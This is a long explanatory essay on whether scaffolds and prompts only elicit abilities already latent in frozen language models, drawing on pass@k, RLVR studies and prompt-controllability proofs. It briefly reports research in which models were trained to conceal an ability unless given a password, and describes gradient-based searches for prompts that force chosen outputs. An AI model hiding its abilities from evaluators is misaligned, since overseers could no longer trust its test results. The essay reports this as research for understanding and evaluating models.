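# What it means for a capability to be already latent in a frozen model

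## What is meant by saying that scaffolding only elicits

A large language model is a program that continues text. A company trains one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts well what comes next in a vast body of writing. The weights of that version then stay fixed, but people can still get more out of it by writing better instructions or by building a program that calls it thousands of times and keeps the best results. People disagree about whether such a program only elicits abilities the model already had or can create abilities the model lacks on its own.

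The dispute concerns frozen models, whose weights stay fixed during the work. If the weights changed, new abilities would be unsurprising.

### From prompt to answer

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. The model itself is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and returns one score for every token in the vocabulary. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), describes the steps that follow. A softmax function turns the scores into a list of probabilities called the next-token distribution. For a token with score z, it computes exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature, and divides by the sum of the same quantity over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary had just three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would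 be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 1, and about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. A lower temperature therefore makes the highest-scoring token more probable.

A decoding method then picks a token from this distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, sometimes after discarding all but the most probable few. The program adds the chosen token to the text, runs the function again, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Under plain sampling, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. A 200-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.9 has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being produced word for word.

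A model with frozen weights computes the same function on every call. Text it generates on Monday affects its output on Tuesday only if someone includes that text in Tuesday's prompt.

Eliciting a capability is one job of a scaffold, the program around a model that writes its prompts, stores and selects its outputs, and calls tools. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) divides a scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control flow, and counts a change as a scaffolding improvement only if the model's parameters stay fixed. Many recent writers call the scaffold a "harness". *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) uses an example from the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

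Some scaffolds also contain an evaluator, a program such as a software test suite or proof checker that scores candidate solutions without the model's help. The scaffold can use these scores to discard bad attempts and show the model the good ones. FunSearch depends on an evaluator to select the best programs proposed by a frozen model.

### The claim and its rival

To elicit a capability is to get a model to show an ability that people think it already has. Strictly, the claim that scaffolding only elicits means that a frozen model already had the ability to do anything it can do with a scaffold, and the scaffold only got it to show that ability. The rival claim is that, for at least some tasks, the scaffolded system has an ability the frozen model lacks.

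A loop that stores text and sorts it by score contains no knowledge of mathematics or programming, which gives some reason to think that a clever result comes from the model's weights. The opposing view also has support, because the model may never produce that result when someone simply asks for it. Both camps agree that the loop and the model were needed, so pointing this out doesn't settle the disagreement.

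The word "elicit" is plainly right when researchers know that an ability is in the model because they made sure it was there. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried various techniques for getting it out without one. Prompting techniques recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions. When a long search produces a mathematical construction, nobody has that kind of knowledge about whether it was in the model, so "already there" needs some other test.

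### How the argument began

The argument developed in 2023, when hobbyists and companies were building GPT-4 into agents such as AutoGPT, a program that gave the model a goal and let it work through the steps. Models and scaffolds have since changed so much that those exchanges are dated, but people still use the vocabulary.

On 31 July 2023 Paul Christiano, who had helped to start the evaluation team ARC Evals, published *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He wanted the team to release more of what it learned about agents, partly because he saw a risk of an "overhang". If companies spent billions on larger models and only millions on the agents built from them, a little extra work on agents might raise performance a great deal. This overhang sounds like latent capability, although Christiano did not describe it that way. Another of his arguments fits the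 rival claim better. He thought better agents would let people "reach any given level of AI using weaker individual models", which attributes the level to the agent and implies that the individual models fall short of it.

In the comments on Christiano's post, people disagreed about a more basic question, whether scaffolds did much at all. A commenter, habryka, wrote that splitting a task across separate model calls improved performance on almost nothing. Christiano conceded that complex agents added only a little so far, but he thought that simple decompositions already mattered and that the trend would soon make complex agents important. Habryka then asked for a single task, not rigged for the purpose, on which splitting up the work beat good prompting. Another commenter offered Voyager, a GPT-4 agent that played Minecraft by writing code. Ablations (experiments that remove one part of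 a system to see what it contributed) had shown that the parts of its scaffold mattered. Habryka accepted the example. It shows that a scaffold can beat a prompt, which is compatible with either claim. The word "elicit" came from a reader who reviewed the post later.

In December 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to measure such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. For each enhancement, they estimated the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation the model would have needed to reach the same score without the enhancement. Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. LATS, an agent scaffold, had a gain of more than 10 on a set of programming exercises, but it took about 80 times as much computation to run.

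The estimates are rough because the team took them from other people's papers and ran no experiments. Several of the techniques also involve further training, so their results aren't evidence about frozen models. Even when the model stays frozen, a gain of 10 means only that a smaller model with a scaffold scores as well as a larger model without one, which doesn't settle whether the smaller model already had the ability. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still presented the finding to governments, stating that such enhancements typically improve a system about as much as five times the training resources would, usually for less than one per cent of the original training computation.

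Harding and Sharadin state the elicitation view most plainly. They list changes to the prompt, sampling procedure and tokenizer that raise a model's scores, and say that these change how the capabilities are elicited but not the capabilities themselves. Their examples are modest, though, and they treat elaborate scaffolds differently, as discussed below.

### Who holds which view now

Writers in 2025 and 2026 often talk about elicitation, but it is harder to find one who says outright that scaffolding does nothing else. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* (2025), by a researcher at the AI company Conjecture, comes fairly close. It holds that models have "untapped capabilities" and that better scaffolds and prompts keep revealing them. Several commenters doubted that much was left to tap. One pointed out that Claude 4 Opus with only a command line scored 67% on SWE-bench, a benchmark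 of real software faults, against 74% for a fuller set-up. Another thought that many failures came from a lack of raw intelligence and that scaffolding could "only help so much". This commenter added that building a scaffold for one task takes human effort and information, which reduces the share of the work that the AI is doing. That is a problem for the claim that scaffolding only elicits, since whatever the human wrote into the scaffold was not in the model.

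*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) raises the same difficulty without a human involved. In its 72 runs, a strong model built scaffolds for a weaker one, and the weaker model's results improved markedly. The strong model did the reasoning once and left the result in the scaffold, so the weaker model did not already have that reasoning. Even so, the paper's conclusion that scaffolding "does not replace raw reasoning capability; it reallocates it" may sound like the elicitation view.

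Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, by contrast, described scaffolds in 2026 as software meant to improve how a model operates or to "unlock new capabilities". They compared 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs the same model under more than one scaffold. After allowing for cost and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in performance than the choice of model. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at a hundredth of the price. The effects were uneven, and on one benchmark the same change helped some models and hurt others. These results are good reasons to take scaffolds seriously, but weaker evidence that they create new capabilities, because doing a task more cheaply or succeeding at it more often is not obviously doing something new.

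Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the term "non-model gains" in *Position* for improvements that do not come from a better base model, including those from scaffolds. They also mention the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve.

Both camps can use the evidence on how the gains vary with the model. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares elaborate coding harnesses with a minimal one and reports that the advantage, 9.6 and 13.6 percentage points at the weaker end, generally shrinks as models get stronger. Stronger models may need less drawing out, or training may have put into the weights what the harness used to supply. *DarwinX* (2026), which describes a method for evolving harnesses, allows for the second possibility when it says that once a model internalises a behaviour, the matching piece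 of harness is unnecessary overhead. *DarwinX* also freezes the model, but only as "a methodological control", to ensure that any improvement is due to the harness. Plenty of other work on frozen models is similarly neutral on whether scaffolding only elicits.

Some writers hold parts of both views. A short article on the introductory site AISafety.info says that scaffolds both augment a model's capabilities and help tease out latent ones. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) deliberately combine the two views in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to his workshop, where a sharper tool lets the same hands reach further without making them more dexterous. They assume, without claiming to have shown, that a new scaffold can extend what a frozen model reaches and that the weights set a final ceiling.

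### What "capability" can mean, and whose it is

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for different things. Suppose a frozen model is working on a packing problem, such as fitting as many equal circles as possible into a square. When asked for a program that packs the circles well, the model writes a mediocre one. But when it is given a decent program to improve, one edit in fifty raises the score. A scaffold prompts the model for edits all night, an evaluator scores each packing, and by morning one of the programs beats the record.

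"Capability" might mean producing that one result, the record-breaking program. The system produced it, and the dispute is about whether the model could have done so. The word might instead mean succeeding across a class of tasks, such as packing problems in general, and one record is weak evidence that either the model or the system can do that. Or it might mean performing a component step, here proposing a useful edit to a program. The model clearly can do this, at a measurable rate, and did not get the ability from the scaffold.

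So it is nearly obvious that the scaffold only elicited the individual edits, though far from obvious that it only elicited the record they led to. Showing that the model could already make each edit doesn't establish the harder claim that it could already produce the record. People who reject that claim can make the opposite mistake of inferring a new general ability from the novelty of a result.

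It also matters whether the capability is supposed to belong to the model or to the whole system of model, scaffold and tools. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the bare function from tokens to scores, and count even the tokenizer and the decoding method as background conditions. The bare function returns only numbers, so any answer a person reads is the output of a system, though a very small one. They regard the boundary between model and system as largely a convention. They propose that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may count as part of the model, and add that when a scaffold becomes complex enough, it seems right to say that it makes a new model. On that view, an elaborate scaffold doesn't elicit anything from the old model, because the evaluation is testing a new one.

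*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, goes further and holds that agency emerges only when a model is coupled with an environment that organises its work. Someone who takes this view and someone who means just the bare function by "model" can agree about every run of an experiment and still disagree about whether the capability was latent.

Whether scaffolding only elicits latent capabilities matters for judging a model's dangers because it affects whether thorough testing before release could in principle find everything the model will later help to do. Goemans and colleagues fear that other people's scaffolds will keep changing what testers need to look for. The question also affects how much reassurance forecasters can take from frozen weights when agents improve their own scaffolds. For this reason, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues want auditors to track changes to the scaffold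 as well as to the model.

What a frozen model already has can be defined in five ways. Under the first definition, it has any capability that someone could sample from it, and under the second, any that some prompt would draw out. The third is more demanding, because a capability is latent only if someone has to add little before it shows. Harding and Sharadin give a fourth, which requires the model to succeed reliably at a task once it is directed at it. Under the fifth, the capability belongs to the whole system, and the model never had it.

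## The view that a model has what it can be sampled to produce

On the simplest account, a frozen model already has whatever it might output. In the weakest version, any probability above zero is enough. By that standard, the record-breaking packing program was already in the model, since there was always some chance that the model would write it if someone just asked for it. This version is extreme, but people rely on something close to it when they argue that a scaffold can only select results the model could have generated anyway.

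### Any probability above zero

For a given prompt and decoding method, a model's support is the set of outputs to which it assigns more than zero probability. Under plain sampling, the support contains every possible text, whatever the prompt. This is because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the product of a text's token probabilities is never zero either. A model asked for a cake recipe therefore has some chance of replying with a champion chess program.

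The chance of sampling a particular output is usually far too small to matter. Suppose a model gives the tokens of a particular 200-token program a geometric mean probability of 0.5. The probability of the whole program is then 0.5^200, or about 6 in 10^61. Someone who had drawn a billion samples every second since the Big Bang would have had about a 3 in 10^34 chance of seeing it.

However, a tiny probability for one exact text doesn't show that the model is bad at the task. There are many ways to write a program that sorts a list, so a model can succeed almost always even though each version is very unlikely. The model's chance of success is the total probability of all the outputs that would solve the task, which is the p in the formulas below. For a record-breaking construction, there may be few such outputs, and nobody can list them in advance and add up their probabilities.

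Research on training offers a stronger argument for taking the support seriously. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more probable. Comparing the frozen model from before training, called the base model, with the trained version can show what the base model could already do. If the base model can produce every solution that the trained version produces, though less often, then training only made existing solutions more frequent, and the ability was latent. The reward resembles the score from a scaffold's evaluator, because both pick out good outputs without supplying any. If even changing the weights in this way can't take a model beyond what it could already produce, a scaffold that leaves the weights alone seems unlikely to do so.

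In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR does have this limit. The model learns only from its own attempts. An answer with zero probability never appears among them, so it never earns a reward and training never makes it more probable. They also work out an idealised case in which training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. If the base model is right 10% of the time, a factor of five makes it right half the time, but no new correct answers appear and the relative probabilities of the existing ones stay the same.

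Softmax gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so a rule that training cannot leave the support excludes nothing. They therefore switch to an "empirical support", which contains only the correct answers whose probability is above a small cutoff, so that a person could expect to see them in a realistic number of samples. But training can raise an answer's probability above the cutoff, and in the idealised case it sometimes will. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in practice. The argument also doesn't transfer neatly to scaffolds, because it concerns the answers to one fixed prompt, whereas a scaffold keeps changing the prompt and therefore the probability of every answer.

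Harding and Sharadin have a counterexample that seems decisive against the weakest version. They imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its prompt and picks each token uniformly at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could produce anything that any language model has ever written. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of writing a particular 200-token program is about 1 in 10^940, which is still more than zero. So if any probability above zero is enough, UNIFORM can prove theorems, pack circles and pass the bar exam. Harding and Sharadin hold that very few claims about its abilities are true. A defender could point out that 6 in 10^61 is enormously larger than 1 in 10^940, but would then be accepting that the size of the probability matters, which contradicts the weakest version.

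The criterion also depends on the decoder. Many people discard unlikely tokens before sampling. In top-p sampling, the decoder keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, drops the rest and rescales. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first two and gives the third a probability of exactly zero. A text that needs a discarded token at any point is then outside the support, so sampling can never produce it. Greedy decoding leaves only one text for each prompt. By this criterion, the same weights have every capability under plain sampling, fewer under top-p sampling, and only those that a single reply displays under greedy decoding. The decoder with the smaller support often works better, because the tokens it discards include stray ones that derail a long answer.

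### Success within k attempts

A natural repair is to count only what would turn up in a number of attempts that someone could actually make. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1%, a pass@128 of 72% and a pass@1024 of more than 99.9% on that problem. Averaging pass@k over a set of problems gives the expected coverage, which is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts.

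Nobody knows p, so researchers estimate pass@k from a batch of samples. If they simply put the observed success rate into the formula, the result is too low on average. Mark Chen and colleagues proposed an unbiased method in 2021, for models that write code. It draws n samples, where n is at least k, and counts the correct ones, c. It then works out what fraction of all the possible groups of k samples would contain at least one success:

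estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups of three, and 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%, whereas the cruder method gives 49%. If fewer than k of the samples are failures, every group contains a success and the estimate is 100%.

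*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses this estimator with 256 samples per problem and recommends reporting pass@k for a range of k, because pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. The best-known experiments on the subject centre on this possibility.

### Base models against their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained with RLVR. They tested mathematics on six sets of problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They gave each base model the same prompt as its trained version, without worked examples, and drew 128 or 1,024 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p threshold of 0.95. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematical problems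 with pictures.

The trained models were well ahead on a single attempt. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then usually overtook them. On Minerva, one of the mathematical sets, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and followed it as training went on. These are its results on problems that it had not trained on, from a set called Omni-MATH:

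| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model's success rate on a single attempt nearly tripled, but the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell by about five percentage points.

Coverage could stay the same after training even if the model solved different problems, so Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. They concluded that the reasoning of the trained models is "bounded by the base model".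 As further evidence, they reported that a trained model's answers are about as predictable to its base model as the base model's own likelier answers, but they checked this on only two problems.

They also applied their test to a model trained on the written-out reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and found that the trained model's coverage was above the base model's throughout. Because the test could detect abilities that came from outside the base model, the result for RLVR is harder to dismiss as a defect of the measure.

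Wu and colleagues found much the same pattern with far more attempts, up to 8,192 per problem in mathematics and 16,384 for some puzzles. In one comparison, a small base model and its trained version both solved 2,388 problems. The base model alone solved another 175, and the trained model alone solved 48. Trained models therefore tend to solve only problems that their base models can already solve, but 48 exceptions are too many to treat this as a strict rule. The models in both studies are small by the standards of 2026, and neither study shows that the pattern holds for much larger ones.

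In the dispute about scaffolding, these results favour the elicitation view, at least for this kind of task. Drawing a few hundred samples from the frozen model and checking them was enough to get most of the reasoning ability that people thought the training had added.

### When the base model cannot be sampled to do it

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the clearest result on the other side in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They devised a new programming language and new puzzles for Manufactoria, an online game from 2010, because they wanted a task that no model could have encountered before. Players of the game build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept tapes that contain a particular sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

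Ordinary pass/fail training failed because a model that never succeeds never receives a reward. The team therefore first gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. This raised the model's score above zero, though it still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles outright. They then switched to the pass/fail reward. The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model reached 100% on the test puzzles.

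If latent means "within reach of 128 attempts", this ability was not latent in the base model. After 12,800 attempts with no successes, one can be 95% confident that the average success rate was below about 1 in 4,000. The rate might have been 1 in 10,000, in which case more attempts would have produced some solutions, or it might have been 1 in 10^30. Finite sampling can't distinguish these rates, so it can't show that an ability is absent from a frozen model, only that it is rarer than some figure.

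A jump in pass@128 from 0% to 100% also needn't mean that the model learned anything wholly new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half of the time. It completes the chain about once in a million attempts, so 128 attempts will almost certainly fail. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, about one attempt in eight succeeds, and 128 attempts will almost certainly include a success. The change in pass@128 makes the ability look new, even though the model could already take every step.

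Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tried to find out why some teams see only sharpening from reinforcement learning and others see new abilities. Because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data a commercial model was trained on, they trained their own small models (100 million parameters) from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then applied reinforcement learning and tested the models on problems with up to 20 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step and the result were right.

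On problems of the length the models had already trained on, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On longer problems it could raise pass@128 too, by as much as 42 percentage points. This worked best when the practice problems had 11 to 14 operations, slightly more than the base model had trained on, because the model sometimes solved them and reinforcement learning could build on those successes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two camps had studied different parts of the range of problems. Ordinary training data covers standard mathematics and programming problems well, so reinforcement learning on them can do little more than sharpen what the model can already do.

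They also varied how much of the original training data consisted of an unfamiliar kind of story problem. When the share was zero or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to carry the models' skills over to these problems. When it was 1%, reinforcement learning succeeded, even on problems requiring 20 operations. The base models had seen only the very simplest problems of this kind, so a little exposure was enough for reinforcement learning to produce a much larger ability. The two sides would dispute whether that ability was already latent in the base models. On the view that a model has what one can sample from it, the ability was latent only if the base models occasionally solved the 20-operation problems.

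*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a fall in coverage does not show that a model has learned nothing. It reports that some problems a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, even though training can lower overall coverage. It attributes the fall to the model continuing to practise problems it already solves, which reduces the variety of its outputs. When the researchers trained only on the problems with the lowest success rate, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Some of the newly solved problems may be due to luck, since another 256 samples from the base model would probably have solved a few of them too, but the rise in pass@256 is harder to explain that way.

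Researchers have also checked whether training adds anything new inside the models, with mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to accompany particular kinds of text. Many features linked to reasoning were already in the base model and grew stronger, but 13 had no detectable link to reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the distribution of final outputs but left the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. These findings are compatible, since one concerns reasoning features in general and the other a specific kind of error. They suggest that whether a capability was "already there" could have one answer for the model's internals and another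 for its outputs.

### The choice of k

The repaired view needs a value for k, and nothing about the model determines what it should be. Wu and colleagues tested a small base model on puzzles that involve colouring a 20-point graph. Its trained version solved 88% of them at the first attempt. The base model solved practically none in one or two attempts, 25% in 128, and 90% in 4,096. Whether the base model counts as able to solve most of these puzzles therefore depends on how many attempts it is allowed.

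Making k as large as possible doesn't help. Whenever p is above zero, pass@k approaches 100% as k grows, so the repaired view turns back into the weakest one and UNIFORM can do everything again. Yue and colleagues recognise that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. They answer that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which people can afford. This is a sensible way to design an experiment, but it's a strange account of what a model has, because it makes the answer depend on the price of computing. If sampling became ten times cheaper, models would gain latent capabilities with no change to their weights.

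A better reason for choosing a particular k would be what somebody plans to do with the successes. For example, someone who needs a correct answer can use one success in a million attempts only if they have a reliable evaluator to identify it. Rare successes can also matter in themselves. Harding and Sharadin note that with some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if there is any situation in which the model does it. But if k is chosen this way, it depends on the user's circumstances as well as the model, so two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether a capability is latent.

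### Lucky guesses

A large k also rewards guessing. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that ignores the question and picks one of these 1,000 numbers at random has a pass@1 of 0.1%, but its pass@1024 is 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%. Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 answers per problem on AIME, so this program would have appeared to solve nearly two thirds of the set. A language model can score even higher without reasoning properly, by guessing numbers that look plausible.

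*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. A 7-billion-parameter base model reached 100% on them with 8,192 attempts per problem. This is little evidence that the model understands probability, since a random guesser who knew the 30 values would reach about 99% with only 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave several replies. The most convincing is that base models also caught up on programming problems, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and guessing almost never works. They also removed the AIME problems that a model could sometimes get right without showing any reasoning, and the pattern was similar on the remaining 18 of 30.

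They also read the reasoning behind rare successes by hand. Of the hardest problems that the base model solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level questions, 24 out of 25 had at least one correct line of reasoning. For the trained model, the figure was 23 out of 25. On the hardest of the filtered AIME problems, the figures were 5 out of 6 for the base model, excluding one unclear case, and 4 out of 6 for the trained model. So most of these successes were not lucky guesses, although there were too few AIME problems to support much of a conclusion.

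Judging whether a model's reasoning is correct is also difficult. Yue and colleagues print two answers as examples of correct reasoning by a base model. One answers a problem about the possessions of 900 residents of a town. Its final attempt uses a valid method, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, when the sum is 2,024. It then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805, when the sum is 905. The two errors of 100 cancel out, so the final answer, 73, is right. A reader could reasonably call this either correct reasoning with careless arithmetic or a wrong solution that reached the right answer by luck.

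In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only when both the answer and the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it, are correct. Reading thousands of solutions by hand was impractical, so they had another language model judge the reasoning and checked its reliability on a sample. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model no longer caught up with its trained version, which was ahead at every K they tried, up to 1,024.

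This seriously challenges Yue and colleagues' conclusion about mathematics, since it suggests that part of the base model's gain at large K comes from right answers with wrong reasoning. It does not affect the programming results. It also depends on the judge, a model with 8 billion parameters, which could misjudge solutions to hard problems. Wen and colleagues still count a single sound solution in 1,024 as a success, so their measure addresses guessing but leaves the choice of K as arbitrary as before.

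### Asking for repeated success

Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the model's attempts are correct. A model that is right half of the time on every problem has a Cover@0.5 of 100% and a Cover@0.8 of zero. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. The two models have the same pass@1, but the first has a higher pass@k at every larger k.

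Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, where the weight at τ is k(1 − τ)^(k−1). For large k, nearly all the weight falls on very low success rates. At k = 1,024, half of it lies below a success rate of about 0.07%. A high pass@1024 may therefore mean mainly that the model succeeds very occasionally on many problems.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on five types of mathematical problem and tested it on versions unlike those in the training data. Before training, it solved 15% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1% in at least four fifths. After training with GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, these figures were 23% and 12%. With a variant of GRPO that encourages exploration, they were 34% and 23%. Random guessing among 30 answers succeeds about 3% of the time, so even the one-fifth threshold rules it out.

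Cover@τ replaces an arbitrary number of attempts with an arbitrary success rate, which is easier to interpret, but it ignores rarer successes that a scaffold can use. In the packing example, one edit in fifty improved the program, and an evaluator identified the improvements. With a threshold of one in five, the model would count as unable to improve the program at all, even though a night of such edits broke the record.

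## The view that a model has what some prompt can draw out

On the second view, a frozen model has a capability if at least one way of prompting it makes it succeed reliably. A model that fails a task under one prompt may succeed nearly every time under another, and it would be odd to say that the better wording gave it the ability.

### The orthodox analysis

Harding and Sharadin call this view the "orthodox analysis" because it resembles a standard philosophical account of "can". On this analysis, a model can do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, including the prompt, it succeeds reliably across the questions that make up the task. They suggest that most people who build and test models assume something like this, but they offer no survey and reject the analysis themselves.

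The analysis easily explains why UNIFORM can't sort a list or prove a theorem reliably. The model picks its tokens at random whatever the prompt, so no prompt will make it reliable at either task. The analysis also allows for failures that don't show a lack of ability. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may get them wrong in a badly lit room even though he still has the ability, and a poor prompt could affect a model in the same way.

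The best evidence for the view comes from two simple techniques. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question, and chain-of-thought prompting encourages the model to write out its reasoning before answering. Both raised scores on many kinds of task without changing the weights, and testers now use them routinely. The success of an instruction to think step by step is especially persuasive evidence, because the same few words go with every problem and contain nothing about the answers. If the model then solves a problem it had been failing, the solution must have come mostly from the weights, so "elicit" seems the right word.

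But most prompts contain more than that, and the analysis doesn't limit what they can contain. Whether the analysis is a good account of latent capability depends on how much a prompt can make a model do.

### How far a prompt can steer a model

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treated prompting as a problem in control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system towards a desired state. They start with a text, x₀, that the person prompting can't change, and place a prompt, u, in front of it. An output y is reachable from x₀ if some u makes the model produce y next. With greedy decoding, the reachable set for prompts of at most k tokens is

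R_k(x₀) = {y : the model outputs y after u + x₀, for some u of at most k tokens}.

They estimated this set for two Falcon models, with 7 and 40 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They took short passages from Wikipedia, chose one target token for each, and searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that would make the target the most likely next token. For all but the shortest prompts, they used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm that uses the model's derivatives to find promising token swaps, tries them and keeps the best.

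On 5,000 passages, a search for prompts could make the token that actually came next in the article the model's most likely next token more than 97% of the time. It could do the same for the model's 75 most likely candidates at least 85% of the time. When targets were drawn from the most to the least likely tokens in the vocabulary, the search succeeded for 46% of them on the smaller Falcon model. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer. These figures are lower bounds, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists.

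They also proved a limit on how far a prompt can change the output of a single attention layer, the part of the network in which tokens influence one another. If the fixed text pushes that output too far from the target, no prompt of k tokens can correct it. The distance a prompt can correct grows in proportion to k, so longer prompts can reach more targets.

These experiments show that short prompts strongly influence the next token, but they are weak evidence about the model's abilities. One token is a small output, and the team chose each target before searching for the prompt. If one ten-token string makes "Paris" the top continuation and another makes it "Lima", the first string doesn't show that the model knows the capital of France.

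### Prompts that contain a program

Mathematical results for longer outputs are more extreme. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* that a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can compute every computable function given the right prompt. A function is computable if some computer program could work it out with enough time and memory. Each function needs only one finite prompt, which works for every input.

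The proof is constructive. Qiu and colleagues devised a programming language that operates on two tapes of 0s and 1s and has seven kinds of instruction: halt, move left, move right, write 0, write 1, jump if the current cell is 0, and jump if it is 1. Any computable function has a program in this language, and the prompt is that program, written in tokens. They then chose the transformer's weights so that it acts as an interpreter, writing down each step and working out what is on the tapes from the steps already written. A computation that takes t steps on an ordinary theoretical machine needs on the order of t log t written steps here. These written steps are essential, because a transformer that has to answer immediately can't tell whether an arbitrarily long string contains an odd or even number of 1s.

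The prompt contains the whole method, although Qiu and colleagues point out that it can't list the answers, since there may be infinitely many inputs. They also designed the transformer's weights for the purpose, and their proof assumes exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention. It doesn't show that training ever produces such a network. Even if training did, the network would be like a Python interpreter, which will run any chess program but which few people would say can already play chess.

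Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, extended the idea to a released model from Meta's Llama 4 series. They used a Lag system, a simple computer that works on a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first two symbols, adds one or two to the end according to a rule, and moves forward one symbol. A Lag system with 1,857 rules and 249 symbols can carry out any computation. An automated trial-and-error search found a system prompt with which the Llama model applied all 1,857 rules correctly under greedy decoding. They infer that one can in principle attribute a model's failure at a computable task to the prompt.

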